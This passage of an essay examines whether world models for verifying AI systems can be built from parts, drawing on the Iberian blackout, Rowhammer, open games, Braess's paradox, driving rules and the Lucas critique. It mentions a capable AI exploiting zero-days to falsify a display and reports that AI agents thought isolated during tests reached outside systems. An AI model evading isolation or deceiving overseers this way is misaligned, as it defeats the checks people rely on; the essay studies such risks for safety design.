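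Every plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the plants that remained. Each loss could cause another, and small-gain conditions are meant to rule out this kind of growing feedback loop.

The disconnection of the Granada transformer in the 2025 Iberian blackout shows that a model's predictions can depend on where the modeller draws the interface between parts. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, gave the voltage on the transformer's 400-kilovolt side as 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) places the protection on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, found that rapid changes on the 400-kilovolt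 side had led to overvoltage on the 220-kilovolt side of such substations. A model that described the plants only by the voltage at the main grid and the official limits would have ruled out this disconnection. Enlit World reports that ENTSO-E's analysis drew attention to other protective devices that measured the voltage away from the point of connection.

Operators had received a small warning earlier, when railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected although the transmission grid's voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, describes this in its account of the day. It inferred that the transformers' owner had adjusted them too slowly, though as the grid's operator it has an interest in where the blame falls. It has also recommended a review of protection settings in the networks that connect generators to the grid.

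We can read the Spanish rules as assume-guarantee contracts. The grid could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, and generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on when they entered service. These guarantees are compatible, but they leave no margin for generators with the 435-kilovolt limit. Power Magazine reports that some protective devices tripped below the required threshold, and some tripped instantly, without allowing time for a brief spike to pass. The guarantees were also circular, because the grid could keep its voltage down only if enough generators stayed connected and absorbed reactive power.

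The emergency system disconnects customers when generators can't meet demand and the grid's frequency falls. It worked as its designers intended and still failed. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI warns can make overvoltage worse. The backup controllers that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI systems could fail in the same way if their designers prepare for the wrong kind of emergency.

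The boundary with France did hold, because protective devices cut the alternating-current lines when the Iberian grid fell out of step. The rest of Europe experienced no significant disturbance. Modern Power Systems reports that the direct effects in France were the loss of about 7 megawatts of demand and the disconnection of one nuclear plant. Engineers can therefore make a system separate into parts when necessary, but they do it with the same kind of device that spread the failure inside Spain.

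To predict the collapse, a composed model would have needed the settings that engineers had actually entered into the protective devices, which the rulebook did not contain. The laws governing the parts were understood well enough for the panel to run simulations, which indicated that a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Facts about the parts were harder to obtain. Gouverneur describes significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators. In October 2025 the panel still did not know why most of the later disconnections had happened. Grid operators also had little information about small rooftop solar systems, many of which seem to have switched themselves off as the voltage rose.

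### Influences outside the interface

The Granada transformer's protection responded to a voltage that an engineer could have added to the model. Some influences, though, are not represented in any diagram of the system. A computer's memory, for example, has a simple declared interface, through which a program writes a value to an address and later reads it back. Proofs about software normally assume that the program reads back the last value written there.

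A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes its rows of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening one row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2014, Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and others tested 129 memory modules and produced errors in 110 of them. The most vulnerable needed only about 139,000 accesses, and a computer can make several times that many in 64 milliseconds. The following year, researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use flipped bits to take control of a Linux computer.

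This undermines the isolation that seL4 gave the verified helicopter software. The kernel stops a program from reading or writing another partition's memory, but Rowhammer requires neither. If the two partitions use neighbouring rows on a vulnerable chip, a hostile program could change the flight software's data by repeatedly reading its own. The kernel's proof would contain no mistake, but it would assume an idealised memory that the helicopter doesn't have.

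Memory cells are nearly independent in ordinary use, because one access has a negligible effect on neighbouring cells and few programs open the same row a hundred thousand times between refreshes. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that make these effects add up. We therefore can't infer much from measurements of normal operation about how well parts will stay separate when something inside the system is searching for a way around the boundary. In 2026, several AI developers discovered that agents they had believed were isolated during tests had reached outside systems.

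Once engineers know about an influence, they can add it to the model. For example, they might allow any bit to flip after a program has opened a neighbouring row more than $N$ times since the last refresh. This is an over-approximation, because most bits would not flip. A proof can use it if the system leaves unused rows between partitions or limits the number of accesses. But $N$ depends on the chip. By 2020, some newer chips with smaller cells failed after fewer than 5,000 accesses, so a limit that was safe for every chip tested in 2014 would have been unsafe on them, even with the same software.

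### How detailed must a world model be?

Dalrymple's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis requires that people can understand a sufficiently accurate world model. Supporters of his plan explained in 2023 that it also requires the model to be precise enough that an AI system verified in it will behave properly in reality, yet to need little enough computation that developers can train the system on it. Dalrymple expected building the model to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but less expensive than the Large Hadron Collider.

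The plan was to model quantum chemistry and everything at larger scales, and leave out physics at smaller scales. A critic with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation objected that this was far out of reach. Simulating the quantum motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and a cube half a millimetre wide, about the size of a grain of sand, contains more than $10^{17}$ cubes of that size. Scientists also still can't reliably calculate whether a material will be a superconductor.

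Defenders replied that the world model would be a coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. Near-decomposability partly supports this reply. Engineers designing a bridge measure the strength of steel samples and assume a lower value in the design. They don't calculate how the atoms in the steel move, because the measured strength already reflects the atoms' behavior under similar conditions.

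In the four-state chain, modellers can put a sound bound on the probability of harm without knowing what happens inside the first block. Suppose reaching the second block is harmful, and the chance of crossing is at most 0.01 per step. The probability of harm within $n$ steps is then at most $0.01n$. For ten steps the bound is 0.10, close to the true value of 0.096. For 100 steps it is 1, which is useless, while the true value is 0.63. Modellers can tighten the bound, but they have to measure the figure of 0.01 or calculate it from a more detailed model, because they can't derive it from the blocks' coarse descriptions.

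The chemist's objection remains strong for plans that depend on fine detail. A capable AI system might design a material or a tiny machine that exploits an effect too subtle for standard approximations, and samples of existing steel would not bound how that design behaves. A cautious verifier could reject every such plan, but such inventions are among the main reasons for wanting a very capable system.

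Another critic asked about *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that a software's maker does not yet know about. Suppose a user wants a guarantee that a screen correctly shows which program is running. An AI system could exploit a zero-day to falsify the display. The critic asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, or whether developers would have to formally verify all the hardware and software. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider would fail.

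The answer was again to over-approximate. The model need not contain the vulnerability if it allows that one may exist. A verifier can then reject any action that might exploit an unknown flaw, leaving only simple, easily checked actions. The guarantee would apply to each action separately, so nobody would have to prove the whole computer free of flaws.

This answer is logically sound, and the HACMS engineers had already done something similar when they planned for an attacker who could do anything inside the Linux partition. But their plan covered only what a program could do through the declared interfaces, and Rowhammer bypasses those. The critic also doubted that any practical method could certify enough actions for a useful AI system. Others similarly doubted that anyone could prove an automated robot factory safe.

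The Iberian grid suggests that cautious assumptions are sometimes practical. A modeller who did not know the protection settings could have assumed that plants might disconnect at any voltage above 420 kilovolts on the main grid. To pass a safety check under that assumption, the operator would have had to keep the voltage lower and hold more equipment ready to absorb reactive power. After the blackout, ENTSO-E's panel recommended measures of this kind and considered them technically feasible. However, the assumption would still have missed the Granada transformer, which disconnected when the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts.

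Critics have complained that the early work focused too much on mathematical foundations and too little on prototypes that would test whether the approach is workable. ARIA later invited teams to build small demonstrations in self-contained environments such as Atari games. These could show whether a verifier leaves an AI system enough freedom to do anything useful, but they would be a weak test of the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, because a game's program already contains all the laws of the game's world.

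## Strategic agents as components

Pumps and transformers respond to what has already happened, but people and firms also respond to what they expect others to do next, which makes each person or firm difficult to model separately. Game theorists often illustrate this with the *entry game*, in which an entrant firm decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent either fights it with a price war or accommodates it by sharing the market.

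| Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | no reply needed | 0 | 2 |
| Enters | Fights | −1 | −1 |
| Enters | Accommodates | 1 | 1 |

Knowing everything about the entrant isn't enough to predict its move, because its best move is to enter if the incumbent will accommodate and to stay out if the incumbent will fight. The tank's equation also left the inflow $q$ open, but the water level at noon depends only on what flowed in before noon. The entrant's move depends on a reply that would come later, and that won't happen at all if the entrant stays out.

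### Games with an interface

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, dealt with this by leaving the future blank until someone joins the parts. Their *open game* is a game with an interface, and its equilibria are defined relative to the context in which the players find themselves. The interface has four types. The players see observations of type $X$ and make moves of type $Y$. Payoffs of type $R$ come back to them from their surroundings, and they pass payoffs of type $S$ back to whoever moved earlier. The game itself consists of a set $\Sigma$ of strategies and three functions:

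$$P : \Sigma \times X \to Y, \qquad C : \Sigma \times X \times R \to S, \qquad B : X \times (Y \to R) \to \mathrm{Rel}(\Sigma).$$

The play function $P$ maps a strategy and an observation to a move. The coplay function $C$ gives the payoff returned to earlier players. The best-response function $B$ takes a context $(x, k)$, where $x$ is what has happened so far and $k$ gives the payoff that would follow each move. It returns a relation, the set of pairs of strategy profiles $(\sigma, \sigma')$ in which each player's strategy in $\sigma'$ is a best response to the other players' strategies in $\sigma$. A strategy profile that is a best response to itself is a *Nash equilibrium*, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

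For each strategy, play and coplay together form a lens, the same kind of pair of maps that connects Moore machines. Myers's *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems* therefore lists both open games and Moore machines among the systems that set one another's parameters. Both maps in a machine carry physical signals, but the backward map in a game carries payoffs from the future to the present, and nothing physical travels that way. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains these backward wires as a player's counterfactual reasoning about how others would react to each move.

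### Joining the entrant to the incumbent

The entrant's component is a single decision, in which the entrant observes nothing and chooses "in" or "out". The choice is a best response when it has the larger payoff under $k$. The context therefore reduces to two payoffs, one for entering and one for staying out.

We can package the incumbent's decision with the payoff table to make the second part. It observes the entrant's move, and its strategy $\tau$ is a plan to fight or to accommodate if entry occurs. It passes the entrant's payoff back. When an open game $G$ comes before an open game $H$, the composition rule builds the context for $G$ out of $H$:

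$$k'(y) = C_H\bigl(\tau,\; y,\; k(P_H(\tau, y))\bigr).$$

To value a move $y$, one runs the second game on it, finds the payoff that the outside world would return, and takes what the second game would pass back. Here nobody moves after the incumbent, so $k'(\text{out}) = 0$, while $k'(\text{in})$ is −1 if the incumbent plans to fight and 1 if it plans to accommodate. The rule then checks each firm against its own context:

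| Entrant | Incumbent's plan | Can the entrant gain by changing? | Can the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Accommodate | No, it would get 0 instead of 1 | No, it would get −1 instead of 1 |
| Enters | Fight | Yes, from −1 to 0 | Yes, from −1 to 1 |
| Stays out | Accommodate | Yes, from 0 to 1 | No, it gets 2 either way |
| Stays out | Fight | No, it would get −1 instead of 0 | No, it gets 2 either way |

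The first and last rows are the two Nash equilibria, but the last depends on an empty threat. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would lose 2 by carrying out its plan, so a sensible incumbent would drop it. The row still counts as an equilibrium because the rule tests the incumbent's plan only after the move the entrant actually makes. Ghani and colleagues point out that their equilibria are weaker than *subgame perfect* ones, which require a best reply after every possible move. Only accommodation meets that requirement.

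Keeping the empty threat is faithful to Nash's definition. Ghani and colleagues state theorems that composing single decisions gives exactly the standard best responses for games with simultaneous moves, and for games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. So best responses can be combined if each part comes with its responses to all contexts. Lists of equilibria can't be, because the entrant has no equilibrium of its own until a context supplies the two numbers. Abramsky recommends fixing failures of compositionality with a richer description of each part, and here the description gains the rest of the game as a parameter.

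A newer approach, *Game Petri Nets* (2026), builds on earlier work in which the equilibrium value of a later game enters the payoffs of an earlier one. In the entry game, this removes the empty threat. Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent's only best move is to accommodate, so the later game is worth 1 to the entrant, who therefore enters. A single value is a much smaller interface than a response to every context, but it exists only if the later game has one equilibrium or the modeller picks one. *Game Petri Nets* presents the two approaches as complementary, with open games describing the flow of information inside each game.

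### A new road that slows everyone down

Adding a part to a correct model of strategic agents can have surprising consequences. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, each going through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes.

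At equilibrium half the drivers take each route, and everyone's trip lasts $2000/100 + 45 = 65$ minutes. Now suppose a one-way road opens from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 use both narrow roads, and the trip then takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route now takes 85 minutes. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the new road, each would save 15 minutes.

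Every old road keeps the same law, so the loss comes from the drivers' choices, which depend on the whole network. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) stress in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs only in networks whose users act independently and do not cooperate. A dispatcher in charge of all 4,000 cars would use the new road sparingly or not at all.

A planner who certified a maximum trip of 65 minutes would therefore have to redo the work after every new road. But some guarantees still hold when roads are added. If each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic, a new road can increase the total travel time at equilibrium by at most a third. Before the road opened, the planner could know that the average trip would take no more than about 87 minutes, without calculating anyone's route.

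Real cities provide weaker evidence. Traffic around central Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and the paradox could explain this. But when cities close roads, some people stop making the trip by car, which would also speed up traffic. The textbook calculation excludes this effect because it holds the number of drivers at 4,000.

### What open games leave unsolved

Checking whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. If 30 players simultaneously choose between two options each, a program can check one proposal with 30 comparisons, but there are about a billion proposals. Computer scientists have proved that even approximate equilibria are hard to find in general. Ghani and colleagues replied that these results treat each game as one block and ignore the structure in how it was built. They hoped this structure would help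 solve games, but left the algorithms for later work.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one move. Ghani and colleagues connect two players so that each one's outcome is the other's move. This gives a coordination game with two equilibria if both want to match, but no equilibrium if one wants to match and the other to differ, because one of them always wants to switch. Players in such games need to randomise, which the 2016 theory did not allow. Later versions cover more general settings, including Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about relevant facts. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to players who accept a nearly optimal payoff. This is more realistic, but it enlarges the set of predicted outcomes. If firms in the entry game accept payoffs up to 1 below their best, three of the four combinations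 of strategies are equilibria, including one in which the entrant stays out even though the incumbent would accommodate it.

When several equilibria exist, the theory does not determine which one will occur. The problem grows as parts are added, since ten unconnected markets like the one in the entry game have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of equilibria. A cautious verifier could require safety in every combination, but that would still assume that the firms reach an equilibrium, which people facing an unfamiliar situation may not do.

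Another difficulty is that one actor may appear in many parts. Suppose the incumbent owns shops in 20 towns and faces a different entrant in each, one town after another. In the first town, fighting costs it 2, the difference between 1 and −1. In every later town where its reputation keeps an entrant out, it gains 1, the difference between 2 and 1. Fighting pays if it deters at least three later entrants. Someone who models each town separately would call the threat empty, and would be wrong if the entrants watch one another. (If everyone is perfectly rational and knows which town is last, the threat unravels from that last town backwards, but a slight doubt about the incumbent's motives is enough to restore it.)

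The first version of open games could not express that two decisions belong to the same firm. Ghani and colleagues treat games as equal if their strategies and best responses match. They note that this oddly makes the two-player *prisoner's dilemma* equal to a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) identified the lack of a notion of a player as a weakness and added one. It also introduced operators for choosing between games and showed how to translate textbook game trees into open games with the same equilibria. A modeller can now declare that two decisions have the same owner, but must still find out whether they do, which may be hard when, for example, the owner is a holding company.

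Side deals are a related problem, because agents can make agreements that no wire in the diagram represents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better for each player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But if the two can sign a binding agreement, both will prefer to cooperate. Similarly, a regulator might count on two firms to undercut each other and find that they have fixed prices instead.

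This problem is severe in blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Those who maintain the ledger can also trade in the markets that run on it, so a bribe or trading profit in one layer may outweigh the fee for honest work in another. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) criticises earlier models of rational behaviour for omitting such interactions between layers and proposes a framework that includes them.

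Finally, agents can change the interface. The entrant could buy the incumbent or lobby for a law against price wars, and neither move is in the set $Y$. A modeller can add these moves once someone thinks of them, but people profit from finding moves that others have overlooked, so a list that was complete last year may now be incomplete. Engineers met the same problem with Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory in a way the interface does not include.

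### What the software has analysed

Researchers at the CyberCat Institute, which applies category theory to games and control, maintain a program for building open games and checking their equilibria. The institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) applies the program to a simplified version of the protocol that the cryptocurrency Ethereum uses to extend its blockchain. In each episode, a proposer may add a block of transactions to the chain, and two validators vote for the block they consider the chain's legitimate end. In the next episode, the protocol rewards those whose choices lie on the branch with the most votes.

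The modellers built the proposer, the validators and the payments as separate open games and joined them into one episode. This made the model easy to revise. As long as the interface stayed the same, they could change the rule for paying validators by editing one component. To analyse a single episode, they supplied a context made up of the chain so far and a function for the rewards that would follow. The program confirms that nobody gains by deviating when everyone else behaves honestly.

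The modellers then changed the context so that a dishonest proposer from the previous episode had held back his block and released it just after the honest proposer added hers. The validators therefore saw two candidate blocks, neither with any votes. Both validators voting for the honest block is an equilibrium, but so is both voting for the attacker's, because the protocol pays each validator for agreeing with the other, whether or not they choose the honest block.

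CyberCat Institute also reports that it is not an equilibrium for each validator to choose at random, because the two might then contradict each other. That risk doesn't fully explain the result, since two players who each toss a coin in a plain coordination game are in equilibrium. Either option matches the other player half the time. Some further detail of the model, such as how ties are handled, must make one block better than the other.

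The exercise shows that the program can reproduce a real weakness from modular parts, though researchers had already described the weakness and an Ethereum expert suggested it as a test. The modellers also left out the choice of timing. In the actual attack, a proposer decides when to release a block and may learn something by waiting, whereas their model starts with the delay already in place. They list timing choices as a challenge for the program and admit that it can't guarantee a useful model. Researchers have used the same approach to model carbon-dioxide certificates, irrigation monitoring in Nepal and contract clauses. These applications show that open games can describe varied situations, but not how well they forecast what people do.

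### Learning by watching and learning by acting

Real agents, unlike the players so far, have to learn how their world works, and Jules Hedges suspects that this creates another obstacle to composition. His argument, in a post for CyberCat Institute (2024), starts from a case where composition works. Suppose a pump is faulty with probability 0.1. A sensor gives a low reading with probability 0.9 if the pump is faulty and 0.1 if it isn't. An alarm then sounds with probability 0.8 after a low reading and 0.1 otherwise. An engineer hears the alarm and wants to know whether the pump is faulty.

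She can reason backwards one stage at a time. Before the alarm, the probability of a low reading was 0.18, and the alarm raises it to 0.637. The pump is faulty with probability 0.5 after a low reading and 0.012 otherwise. Combining these gives

$$0.637 \times 0.5 + 0.363 \times 0.012 \approx 0.32,$$

which is also the answer from treating the sensor and alarm as one device. In general, if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are two uncertain stages and $\pi$ is the initial belief, then

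$$(\varphi\,;\psi)^\dagger_\pi \;=\; \psi^\dagger_{\pi;\varphi}\,;\,\varphi^\dagger_\pi,$$

where the dagger means reasoning backwards by Bayes' law. The second stage needs to know only the belief that the first stage passes forward. Hedges conjectured this rule in 2019 and Toby Smithe proved it a few months later, though both think that some people knew it already.

Exact backward reasoning is often too slow, so programs learn approximations to it. Hedges says learning the last stage first and then working back gives the right result for the whole chain. This is *passive* inference, because the laws of the sensor and alarm are fixed and the program learns only to interpret them. In *active* inference, as he uses the term here, the program learns to predict and interpret at the same time, so each stage learns from beliefs that another stage is still changing. Hedges and Smithe think the stages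 can settle on false beliefs even if the environment never changes.

They have not proved this, and their conjecture concerns one family of learning methods. It might be false, or someone might find a method that avoids the problem. Hedges hopes that the resulting emergent behaviour could explain intelligence and creativity, though his only evidence is a lack of other candidates. But his description of the difficulty fits many social situations. Active inference also commonly covers systems that act to make their predictions come true. If several such systems share an environment, as when two firms study each other's pricing, each is part of what the others have to learn, so none of them has a fixed law to learn.

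### Allowing any action

A verifier can avoid these difficulties by not predicting what the agents will do. The world model then allows every action available to them, and the proof has to hold for all of those actions. This over-approximates people's behavior, as HACMS did for attackers.

In the entry game, an entrant who assumes nothing about the incumbent can guarantee itself 0 by staying out, but only −1 by entering. When players see every move, these guarantees are easy to combine by taking the largest one among the options at each of the entrant's moves and the smallest at each of the incumbent's. A single number then summarizes the part of the game after entry, however long the price war might last, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the incumbent wants. However, an entrant who chooses by these guarantees never enters, although a sensible incumbent would accommodate it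 and both would get 1.

For Braess's roads, the method gives a useful limit on travel time but misses the main effect. No matter how the 4,000 drivers choose their routes, a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes and a wide one 45, so no trip takes more than 85. This limit is the same with and without the road from A to B, so a planner who relied on it would not learn that the new road adds 15 minutes to every trip.

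The approach works best where a machine enforces rules that limit what anyone can do. *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) analyses blockchain protocols this way, aiming to certify that users who follow a protocol cannot lose money, regardless of how others behave. Its method splits a large game into smaller ones and combines the results, which greatly reduces the computing time. If the property holds, the software extracts a strategy as a certificate, and if not, it produces a counterexample. As in the entry game, safety from loss does not mean that the protocol is worth using. The proof also covers only moves inside the protocol, so it does not rule out losses from a stolen password.

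An oncoming driver on a two-way road could swerve across the centre line when 20 metres away. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, they meet 0.4 seconds later, too soon for any controller to prevent a collision. A verifier that allows for every possible action by other drivers would therefore have to reject any trip on such a road.

### A code of conduct for drivers

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) assumes instead that other drivers behave reasonably, and defines "reasonably" in formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. They argued that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them steers into it. Their rules formalise ordinary good driving: keep a safe distance, don't cut in recklessly, give way even to some drivers who don't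 have right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

The rule for following another car shows how this works. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. During a response time $\rho$ the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$, after which it brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The safe gap is

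$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car still covers.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, $a = 2$ and $b_{\min} = 4$ metres per second squared. The rear car then needs 159 metres to stop. The gap depends on what its designers assume about the driver in front, and it determines how many cars, each 5 metres long, one lane can carry:

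| Assumption about the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| It may stop instantly | 159 m | about 660 |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 103 m | about 1,000 |
| It brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 47 m | about 2,100 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so human drivers evidently count on the car in front not to brake as hard as it could. Stronger assumptions about other drivers allow more traffic but give the safety guarantee more ways to fail. If the designers assume that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that keeps the minimum gap and brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at 34 km/h.

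RSS is an assume-guarantee contract for drivers. If every driver follows its rules, nobody crashes. A car that follows them when others don't may still crash, but by the rules' definition it will not have caused the crash. This is more useful for a manufacturer's legal defence than for a passenger's safety. ARIA's guarantee limits the probability of harm regardless of blame, so it also requires an estimate of how often other drivers break the rules. Safety engineers can measure that frequency more easily than they can predict each driver's next move. If a car meets 1,000 drivers a day and each breaks a relevant rule with probability one in a million, the chance of meeting any breach that day is at most one in a thousand, even if the breaches are not independent.

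Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars. The measured frequency may not last if drivers start cutting into the 103-metre gap. A modeller can safely assume that people will follow a code of conduct only while they have reasons to, so game theory is needed again. This time the task is easier, because the modeller only has to check whether anyone would gain by breaking a particular rule, not find everything that might happen. The open-games software can already do this kind of check. In the Ethereum model, both honest voting and voting for the attacker's block passed.

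## Institutions and economies as components

Most regularities in social life depend on people's reasons for acting. Drivers, for example, keep a safe distance only while they have reasons to. Similarly, a stable pattern in a market may disappear when a government changes its policy to take advantage of it. A world model that includes an economy therefore needs invariant parts, whose laws of behaviour stay the same when other parts or policies change. Economists have been looking for such parts since at least the 1940s.

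### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) used a car to explain the difficulty. On a flat, dry road, a driver could record the top speed for every position of the accelerator in a table, then use the table to drive at any chosen speed. But the table might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, and it would not explain how a car works. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are more dependable because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called this property *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch.

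Economists widely regard this work as the founding document of modern econometrics, the statistical measurement of economic relations, though they interpret it in very different ways, as Hoover (2012) notes in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*. It also contains an early version of the idea of building a world model from parts. In an economy, everything depends on everything else, but each firm or household takes certain things as given. Haavelmo suggested that a model of the whole economy could be built from open systems for each sector, with one sector's outcomes serving as another's given conditions.

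A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that unemployment $u$, in per cent, depends on inflation $\pi$ and on the inflation that people expected, $\pi^e$:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. For twenty years everybody expects 2 per cent, while actual inflation varies between 1 and 3. The data from those years fit a simpler equation perfectly:

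$$u = 6 - 0.5\,\pi.$$

A government that trusts this equation will conclude that 4 per cent inflation brings unemployment down to 4 per cent. At first it does, but once people expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and the country is left with higher inflation.

Haavelmo distinguished a factor's *potential influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its *factual influence* in a particular set of data. In the example, expected inflation has a large potential influence but no factual influence, because it did not change in twenty years. A statistician would find no effect from it and leave it out. Haavelmo thought this was often the greatest difficulty in economic research. Observed relations look simpler than theory implies, so economists leave out the elements that could explain a later break.

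Haavelmo called an equation such as $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ *confluent*, because it combines two relations, the original equation and the fact that people expect 2 per cent inflation. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it came from, and is usually less so. To measure autonomy, Haavelmo imagined all the structures the economy might have and asked what share of them satisfies the relation. If expected inflation could be 2, 3, 4 or 5 per cent, and we count these cases equally, the confluent equation holds in one of the four cases and the original equation holds in all of them.

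Both equations fit the twenty years of data equally well, so the data cannot show which one is autonomous. Haavelmo wrote that finding out takes factual knowledge and intuition about which changes are likely. He called the construction of autonomous systems an art, which suggests it would be hard to automate.

### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, governments were using large econometric models to compare policies, many of which contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were worthless. The models' equations describe how people decide, and people's best decisions depend on the circumstances they expect, including government policy. Any change of policy will therefore systematically change the equations.

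His example of a tax credit for investment gives an idea of the size of the error. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such a credit by treating it as permanent. If firms know that a credit is temporary, they have a reason to buy machinery before it ends. Lucas calculated the ratio between the effect of switching on a credit that comes and goes and the effect that the Hall–Jorgenson method predicts:

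$$\frac{1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}.$$

Here $r$ is the yearly cost of capital, $\delta$ is the yearly rate of depreciation, $q$ is the probability that a credit now off will be on next year, and $p$ is the probability that a credit now on will stay on. With $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one ($q = 0.2$, $p = 0$) has about 4.5 times the predicted effect. Lucas assumed for convenience that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic delay to reduce this figure somewhat.

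The models Lucas criticised forecast well in the short term, and he praised them for it. Forecasters kept them on track by adjusting them whenever recent predictions had erred in one direction. But he argued that a good forecasting record is no evidence about the effects of a new policy. The same applies to the monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for a world model. In the inflation example, a monitor would have shown a perfect fit for twenty years and for the first months of the new policy.

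Lucas did not conclude that nobody can predict the effects of policy. He proposed writing the rest of the economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F\bigl(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta(\lambda),\, \varepsilon_t\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the current setting of policy and $\varepsilon$ random shocks. The new element is $\theta(\lambda)$, which makes people's behaviour $\theta$ depend on the rule $\lambda$ that generates the policy. For a composable model, this means that a wire carrying today's inflation rate or tax credit from the government to the households is not enough. The interface also has to carry the rule that people believe the government is following, much as an open game receives a whole context and not just a payoff.

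This works only if people know the rule. When a government changes course without announcing it, people find out gradually and in their own ways, and Lucas thought that nobody could forecast their response. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict citizens' reactions "must take the latter into their confidence". An engineer might call this condition an assumption in a contract, under which households will respond as the model predicts provided that the government follows a stable rule they understand.

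### Are tastes and technology invariant?

Many economists answered Lucas by building models from what they call *deep parameters*, chiefly people's preferences and the technology available to firms. People's plans change with policy, but the hope is that what they want and what they can make do not. Lucas's own model of inflation illustrates the approach. Each seller sees the price of his own goods but not the general price level, so when his price rises he has to guess whether demand for his goods has grown or all prices are going up. How much he produces in response then has two factors. One, $\beta$, reflects how easily goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas expected it to be reasonably stable. The other factor is

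$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of prices in individual markets around the general level and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. This factor depends on policy. If the two variances are equal, it is one half. If an erratic government triples $\sigma^2$, it falls to one quarter, because sellers have learned to put most price rises down to general inflation. So if the coefficient of 0.5 in our first equation arose in this way, it would drop to 0.25. The equation that looked autonomous is confluent as well, and a deeper one lies beneath it. Haavelmo had warned that autonomy is relative in just this sense.

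There are good reasons to doubt that preferences and technology are themselves fixed. Lucas noted in passing that production technology drifts. Preferences, or at least the norms that govern them, can also respond to policy. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, several Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy, or they may have learned that nothing worse than a small fine would happen to them.

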